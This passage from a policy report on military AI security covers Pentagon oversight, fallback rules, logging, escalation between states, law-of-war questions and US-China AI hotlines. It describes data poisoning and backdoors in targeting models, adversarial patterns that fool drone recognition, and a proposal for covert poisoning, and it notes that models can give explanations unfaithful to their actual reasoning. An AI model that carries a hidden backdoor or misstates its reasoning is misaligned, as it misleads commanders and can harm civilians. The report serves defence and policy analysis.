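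Congress has taken a broader approach than the directive. Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act requires a Pentagon-wide team to assess AI models. Lawfare reports that the team's framework must include testing procedures and security requirements. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* says the team was due by June 2026 and the framework is due by June 2027. Maven had helped choose thousands of targets well before June 2026. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) adds that the Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028 and that the team ends by 2030.

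Two other sections of the FY2026 NDAA deal with security more directly. Section 1512 gave the Pentagon 180 days from December 2025 to write a cybersecurity policy for AI and required a report on threats by 31 August 2026, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). Section 1532 bans the Pentagon from using AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, with exceptions such as for research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The ban blocks one way a corrupted model could reach the Pentagon, but it doesn't stop an American company from collecting poisoned web pages as training data.

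The joint NSA guidance on AI data security is advisory, but its audience includes the owners of national security systems and defence companies. It recommends retesting a model whenever new data or user feedback enters it, which would be demanding for an AI-DSS that takes in new data every day. It also advises that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input, which is in tension with the use of AI during the Iran conflict to help lower the classification of intelligence.

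Enforcing such rules takes staff. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, reported on the Pentagon's responsible-AI programme. According to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026), the division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February, and 29 of the programme's 64 planned efforts were still incomplete in April. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

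GAO also surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But if nobody monitors a system after deployment, manipulation could go undetected for a long time.

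The Pentagon is also changing who tests autonomous systems. According to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, a reorganisation that began in September 2026 will probably make one task force responsible for their operational testing, training and deployment. Combining these jobs could make the tests more realistic, but it also gives the testers a reason to approve systems quickly.

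### Fallbacks, varied models and logs

Filters for poisoned data and false messages make an attack less likely to succeed. An armed force also has to limit the damage when one gets through. The Atlantic Council recommends that NATO keep backup systems for passing on information and rehearse using them.

For an AI-DSS, the hardest part of a fallback is the loss of capacity. CSIS estimates that without Maven, American forces could have struck only about a tenth as many targets on the first day of the Iran war. Commanders would have to know beforehand which work to continue, and staff would need to practice working without the system, because people lose skills they no longer use.

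They also need a rule for when to switch. If p is the chance that an opponent has manipulated the system, H the harm from continuing to trust it and C the cost of pausing, a pause is worthwhile when

p × H > C

If an attack would do 50 times as much harm as an hour's pause, a suspected probability of attack just over 2 percent justifies stopping for that hour. Commanders cannot measure these values precisely, but agreeing on a rough threshold in advance is easier than arguing about it during an attack. Forces should also rehearse returning to normal operations, because an opponent could otherwise use repeated false alarms to keep them in their slower mode.

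A backup channel helps only if the same attack cannot disable it. Two radio networks that depend on one satellite or power supply may fail together. The same is true of models. Reliability engineers use a simple formula for backups that share some of their weaknesses:

chance that an attack fools both = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

Here p is the chance that an attack fools either model, and β is the share of that chance that comes from weaknesses the two have in common. If p is 10 percent, the results are:

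| Weaknesses in common (β) | Chance that an attack fools both models |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| All | 10% |

Two models adapted from the same public model may be near the bottom of the table. In a swarm, running different models on different drones could prevent one pattern from fooling every drone, but it won't help if the drones that recognise the deception follow the others.

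The Atlantic Council warns that complex AI systems can make foreign interference hard to distinguish from an ordinary failure. To tell them apart, investigators need logs of the original inputs, the exact version of the model, the documents it retrieved, its recommendation and what the officer saw. The NSA guidance recommends recording changes to data in a signed log that people can add to but not alter, so that an intruder cannot erase the evidence unnoticed.

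Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want the Pentagon to preserve the model's written reasoning. They suggest requiring suppliers to make this reasoning faithful and to declare any limits on interpreting it. These supplier requirements are important because a model can write a convincing explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

Since September 2026, the Pentagon has required software teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved when they use AI, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The rule covers AI used to write and test software, not AI that recommends targets, but similar records for AI decision-support systems would let the Pentagon find every unit that uses a compromised model.

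Somebody must then have the authority to withdraw the model. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend naming one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that uses AI to generate targets or recommend lethal force. That person could stop a doubtful strike, but a central office would still have to recall the model from every other unit. The order to stop using Claude allowed six months, which may be reasonable in a contract dispute but is far too long if an enemy is exploiting a backdoor. To recall a model within hours, the force needs a replacement it has already tested.

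The House Armed Services Committee's draft proposals for 2027 include a Pentagon programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Such reports could warn other units about a problem before they encounter it. The draft also includes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly, which would leave less time for testing unless the Pentagon adds testers.

### What protection costs

The most obvious drawback of checking one model against another is that it slows decisions. If two independent models each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly 5 percent of the time, they will disagree in 9.5 percent of cases. At the thousand decisions an hour the Army hopes to reach, people would have to resolve 95 disagreements an hour, even without an attack. Running a second model also requires more computing power and another round of tests after each update.

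Logs take up storage. A single video feed at 5 megabits per second produces 54 gigabytes a day, so 100 feeds produce 5.4 terabytes. An enemy may capture a log kept on board a drone, but sending the log home takes up radio capacity and may reveal the drone's position.

Physical protection adds weight. The Atlantic Council notes that shielding and hardening reduce endurance and conflict with the trend towards cheaper weapons. In the simplest model of a hovering drone, the power it needs is proportional to weight^1.5, so adding 10 percent to the weight raises the power by about 15 percent and cuts a 30-minute flight to 26 minutes.

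Money spent on protecting drones could instead buy more of them. Suppose a budget of $200,000 pays for 100 unprotected drones at $2,000 each, or 83 drones with an extra $400 of sensors and shielding on each. If an attack disables 10 percent of the protected drones, about 75 remain. Protection leaves the force with more working drones only if the same attack would disable more than 25 percent of the unprotected ones.

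## What could manipulation lead to between states?

Even if an attacker manipulates a military AI system only to win a battle, a false target could lead one country to fire on another's ship. A government whose software fails may also blame a rival that had nothing to do with the failure.

The main study of this danger is *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026), which RAND Europe wrote for the British Foreign Office. It examines how attacks on AI in armed forces and critical infrastructure could affect strategic stability. A companion study, RAND's *Future C2 and Counter-C2 systems* (2026), defines strategic stability as a condition in which no state believes it can gain a decisive advantage through force, including by striking first or escalating a conflict. Because stability depends on what states believe, a weakness in an AI system can be destabilising even if nobody has exploited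 it.

### What RAND Europe found

The researchers analysed five scenarios to illustrate the range of possible consequences. Scenarios can show how a crisis might develop but not how likely it is.

One finding is that British defence loses credibility with allies and adversaries if they think its AI is easy to manipulate, whether or not they are right. That gives a government a reason to keep quiet about attacks it discovers. RAND Europe instead recommends sharing information about incidents with allies and reviewing each serious attack.

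The study also finds that attacks on AI may shift the balance between offence and defence in the attacker's favour. The evidence for this is mixed. Some attacks are very cheap, such as buying expired web addresses to poison a public dataset, but Zhang and colleagues found in 2022 that many attacks meant to hide objects were impractical. A general who cannot check that a backdoor still works has little reason to start a war because of it, but one who already expects a war might use it early, before a software update removes it.

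Non-state groups can also carry out some of these attacks, which makes it harder to establish who was responsible. Many more actors could post a forged photograph online than could alter a record on a classified network.

The other two findings concern confusion between malfunctions and attacks, and the links between conventional and nuclear command. Both are central to the argument that manipulation could cause a war nobody intended.

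### From a malfunction to a suspected attack

The escalation argument is that a system fails, nobody can tell why, leaders suspect an attack, and they have to respond before they can find out.

Military AI does fail without enemy interference, as the false report about the Chinese ship showed, but it is less certain that the cause would stay unclear. In November 2026, the United States had a run of failures that looked as if they might be connected. According to KSL's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, an Associated Press report, Microsoft's email and office services failed on the 11th. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures nationwide for more than four hours on the 13th. JPMorgan Chase had payment delays on the 16th, and a classified National Security Agency (NSA) network went offline on the 17th. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the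 worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) cites an analysis that found no comparable run since August 2013.

Officials found no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft blamed a hidden defect in a network fix, and JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. But the Associated Press learned later that month that someone had broken into an unclassified CIA system that handles open-source intelligence. It was not clear who was responsible or what information they had reached. An AI-DSS could draw on such a system, although there is no report that the intruder planted anything.

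The outages show that accidental faults can resemble a coordinated attack, but officials did not mistake them for one. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA failure to security patches on the day it happened. Engineers know when they last changed a network, so they can start by checking that change. They would have fewer clues if an AI-DSS slowly began to rank the wrong targets first, because nothing would have stopped working and there might be no single change that explained the problem. The cause could remain unclear for much longer.

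Whether leaders then suspect an attack depends heavily on what they already expect. Suppose a system fails by itself on 2 percent of days, and an attack always makes it fail. The table applies Bayes' rule to a failure today.

| Situation | Chance of an attack before the failure | Chance after the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, reliable system | 1% | 34% |
| Crisis, reliable system | 10% | 85% |
| Crisis, system that breaks down on 20% of days | 10% | 36% |

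A crisis alone raises the estimated probability of an attack from 34 to 85 percent, even though the failure is the same and nobody has learned anything more about its cause. An unreliable system leads to fewer false accusations, but it also gives a real attacker better cover. The November outages came just before a friendly meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. If they had come during a military standoff over Taiwan, American leaders might have found it much harder to believe they were a coincidence.

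The last step, a shortage of time, is the most disputable. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, who warn that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Automatic defences could make this worse. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* describes a sequence in which one country's defensive AI reacts to suspicious activity, and the other country takes the reaction for an attack and retaliates before officials have worked out what happened.

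The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warns that a recommendation from an opaque AI decision-support system can also bias a leader towards acting. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, write that AI can overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis.

In many cases, though, leaders could take more time. A government that suspects someone has corrupted its targeting software can switch it off and investigate for weeks, though this would slow its campaign. It can't wait if it fears losing the ability to respond at all. SIPRI cites autonomous weapons that could find and destroy nuclear forces, because they threaten a country's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). The escalation argument is therefore much stronger for failures that affect nuclear forces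 than for those on an ordinary battlefield.

A malfunction ends in retaliation only if all three steps after it happen. If each step has a 20 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of retaliation is 0.8 percent. If a crisis raises each of those chances to 60 percent, the chance of retaliation rises to about 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how the same failure could be harmless in most years and very dangerous during a crisis.

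### Does it matter that the weapon uses AI?

By contrast, the Atlantic Council concluded from a workshop in Washington that the choice of target, the damage and the casualties drive escalation, and that using AI doesn't in itself raise or lower the threshold for using nuclear weapons. Participants imagined an attack by large numbers of AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region and ranked NATO's possible responses by how escalatory they seemed. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons such as lasers. They considered a nuclear explosion designed to disable electronics highly escalatory and politically unacceptable.

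This is useful evidence against the idea that leaders would panic simply because a weapon contained AI. But it comes from the judgments of workshop participants, who did not have to make the decision under fire. The exercise also started from an attack, and did not cover what NATO would do if its own software failed and it couldn't tell whether Russia was responsible.

The two positions can both be right. Physical effects may drive escalation, and manipulation can change those effects by sending a missile to the wrong place. It can also change what a government believes has happened. The Atlantic Council itself warns that the speed and opacity of AI leave more room for misperception and miscalculation.

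### When conventional and nuclear forces share a network

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the network that warns leaders of an attack and carries their orders to nuclear forces. It may share satellites, radars or data links with conventional forces, which analysts call entanglement. RAND Europe warns that an attack on a conventional system could hit NC3 by accident.

A country might corrupt the data from a satellite to protect its tanks from air strikes. If the satellite also watches for missile launches, which the attacker might not know, the other country may conclude that somebody is trying to blind it before a nuclear attack. RAND has a separate project on this problem in a possible war between NATO and Russia, where complex modern networks make conventional actions hard to distinguish from nuclear ones. Jamming carries the same risk, so even the electronic warfare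 that the Baltic workshop favoured could be dangerous if it affected a link that also has a nuclear role.

False information can also reach NC3 through the intelligence it relies on. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) describes how compromised surveillance software could falsely show an imminent threat. She also warns that a country that has deceived its rival's systems may be tempted to strike while it has the advantage, and that a country whose conventional forces collapse after an attack on its networks might consider a limited nuclear strike as a last resort.

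Saltini gives no case in which any of this has happened, and she notes that nuclear powers have hesitated to put AI into the critical functions of NC3. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi endorsed the principle that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The principle rules out a launch ordered by a machine, but it doesn't protect a president from acting on false information. Better checks on that information would help more. RAND's *Implications of the future information environment for the UK's nuclear strategy* (2026), a study for the British defence ministry, recommends tools for verifying and cross-checking information, along with procedures that reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

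### A distorted decision or a local accident

A misled AI-DSS is the greater danger between states because its output can be passed up the chain of command. A targeting officer, a regional commander and a president may all receive the same false assessment, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. A misled system can also affect many strikes at once. Bresnick and Probasco, in the article reposted by Homeland Security News Wire, warn that an attacker who intends only to fool a targeting system may also cause economic losses, civilian harm and possibly escalation.

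A manipulated swarm can do damage only where its drones can fly. It is more likely to crash, fail in its mission or strike the wrong object than to change a government's view of a rival. Such an accident is also visible, which makes it easier to explain. No study has directly compared swarms with decision-support systems, so this conclusion is inferred from how they are built.

A manipulated swarm could escalate a conflict between states. A swarm given false position data might cross a border, and one that misidentified a target might hit a nuclear early-warning radar. The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS, 2025) warns that drones could also misinterpret routine actions as hostile and set off a cycle of countermeasures. Two swarms on either side of a ceasefire line might start such a cycle before an operator noticed. Still, an attack near nuclear forces does not automatically lead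 to nuclear war. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine deliberately used drones to strike Russian bases housing bombers, some of them nuclear-capable, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear strike.

### Ruse, perfidy or attack

The law of war permits a great deal of deception. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions allows ruses, such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Striped trucks, tyres on bombers and Maurin's staged radio calls all appear to count as ruses, whether they deceive a person or a machine.

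The protocol forbids killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, with the intent to betray that trust. Soldiers commit perfidy if they pretend to be civilians to get close and open fire. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but older rules that bind it also prohibit killing or wounding by treachery.

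The definition of perfidy is hard to apply to machines because it refers to the enemy's confidence and belief. Suppose a printed pattern makes a drone's recognition model label an armoured vehicle as an ambulance, while any person would still see an armoured vehicle. The stronger argument seems to be that this can be perfidy, because the drone's software is applying the protection that its commanders owe to ambulances. If enemies exploit that protection, commanders will have a reason to remove it, which would put real ambulances in the kind of danger the rule is meant to prevent. One could argue against this that there is no perfidy because no human being believed anything. On either view, the deception would not be perfidy unless the crew used it to kill, injure or capture someone. Using it just to escape would not meet the definition, though painting a real red cross on the vehicle would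 still break a separate rule on the emblem.

The same reasoning applies to poisoned training data. If an army poisoned the data so that enemy drones classified its troop carriers as civilian trucks, then used those carriers in an assault, its conduct would be close to perfidy. If the poisoning instead made the drones fail to detect the carriers, the army would have a better claim to a lawful ruse, because the drones would not be classifying the carriers as protected.

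Whether corrupting data is an "attack" matters because the strictest rules on protecting civilians apply to attacks. The protocol defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 study by an international group of legal experts, counts a cyber operation as an attack if it can reasonably be expected to injure or kill people, or to damage or destroy objects. Most of its experts did not regard data as an object, so altering a file would not be enough by itself.

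By this test, poisoning a model so that it misses a launcher would probably not be an attack, but poisoning it so that it fires on the wrong building would be, even though the victim's own missile does the damage. Poisoning that only makes the model less accurate overall falls between the two. The attacker would have to judge, perhaps years in advance, how many civilians the model's mistakes might kill.

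Responsibility for those deaths could fall on both sides. The force that fires must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military, and blaming the software would not excuse a failure to check. An officer who made reasonable checks and was still deceived would probably not be guilty of a war crime, since most war crimes require intent or knowledge. An attacker who deliberately directed the weapon at civilians could be guilty, and one who foresaw the danger and ignored it might also have broken the law. Courts would need reliable logs to decide who was responsible, and without them each government could blame the other.

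### The case for covert poisoning

In a Lieber Institute article, Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, calls for covertly poisoning rivals' military AI. He argues that the United States could do this in peacetime under Title 50, the part of American law that governs covert action and requires a formal presidential finding and notification of Congress. Conti thinks poisoning would be cheap to carry out and expensive to counter. It could also work without causing any misidentifications, because a rival that stopped trusting its software might return to slower human methods.

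He recommends applying the principles of the law of war as policy, even where they are not legally binding before a conflict. The United States would target only military systems, and a backdoor would respond only in clearly defined military situations.

Conti acknowledges that rivals could poison American systems in return, and that the United States is especially exposed because it relies on open, commercial and foreign data. He also acknowledges that an adversary might keep using a corrupted weapon that harmed civilians, then blame Washington if it found signs of interference, and that poisoning could weaken trust in AI around the world. He still believes that national security justifies poisoning operations if they have enough legal and ethical oversight.

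A more serious objection is that a backdoor may not stay within the limits its designers set. In poisoning experiments, the TNO team's detectors often misread unmarked vehicles too, and in Clarke and colleagues' tests clean data activated a dormant backdoor. An attacker who cannot inspect the finished model can't confirm that the promised safeguards will protect civilians.

The legal argument is also weaker because poison planted in peacetime may take effect during a war, when the rules on civilians are fully binding. American authorisation doesn't make an operation lawful under international law either. And if a rival discovered a backdoor in its targeting software, it might reasonably see it as preparation for an attack, whatever Washington intended. Conti counts enemy misfires as a benefit, but a misfire by a nuclear-armed state is the kind of event that RAND Europe worries about.

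### Red lines and a hotline

RAND Europe recommends that states agree on red lines, response options and communication channels with their adversaries. Sisson proposes that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would prohibit AI from deciding by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a common definition of "meaningful human control", since both countries could otherwise use the phrase for very different practices. Neither government has adopted the proposals.

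These limits mostly concern what AI may do without a person, so they would not clearly stop a person from ordering the manipulation of an AI system that feeds information to nuclear commanders. A promise not to manipulate such systems would cover that case, but neither side could easily verify it, because poisoning is hard to detect even in one's own models.

The two governments have made more progress on communication. After their September 2026 summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that calls them "SI incidents", after Trump's preferred term, super intelligence. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), China's foreign ministry said the two sides would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications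 between their militaries.

The announcement left out most of what the channel would need to work. Fakti.bg's *US, China set up AI incident hotline* notes that it gave no format, institutions or procedures. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, who asks what counts as an incident and who will run the channel on each side. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks an AI agent breaking into websites is a likely reason to use the channel. He says both governments would first need to require their companies to report such events, and then agree when to tell the other side. Sisson would have the channel cover deliberate attacks that use AI as well as accidents, and would bring in the two leaders quickly if an incident affected nuclear command.

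The usual model for a permanent crisis line is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987. Al-Sayed (2026) explains in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* that the American and Russian centres still keep a line open around the clock. A permanent line means that neither side has to find the right official in the middle of a crisis, but somebody still has to answer it. BOL News reports that experts doubt how well the existing US-China military channel would work when events move fast.

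A hotline would probably help more with a swarm than with an AI-DSS. If drones cross a border by mistake, both sides can see them, and the country that sent them could quickly call to explain that no one ordered an attack. A country that suspects someone has poisoned its targeting software has much less reason to call, because the other side would deny it and asking might confirm to the attacker that the poisoning had worked.

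Trump and Xi went a little further in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the account from China's state news agency, in which Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI under human control. Bessent's wording does not define which actions are major. The agreement as he described it would also have allowed the attempt to board the Chinese ship, since people made every decision in that case.
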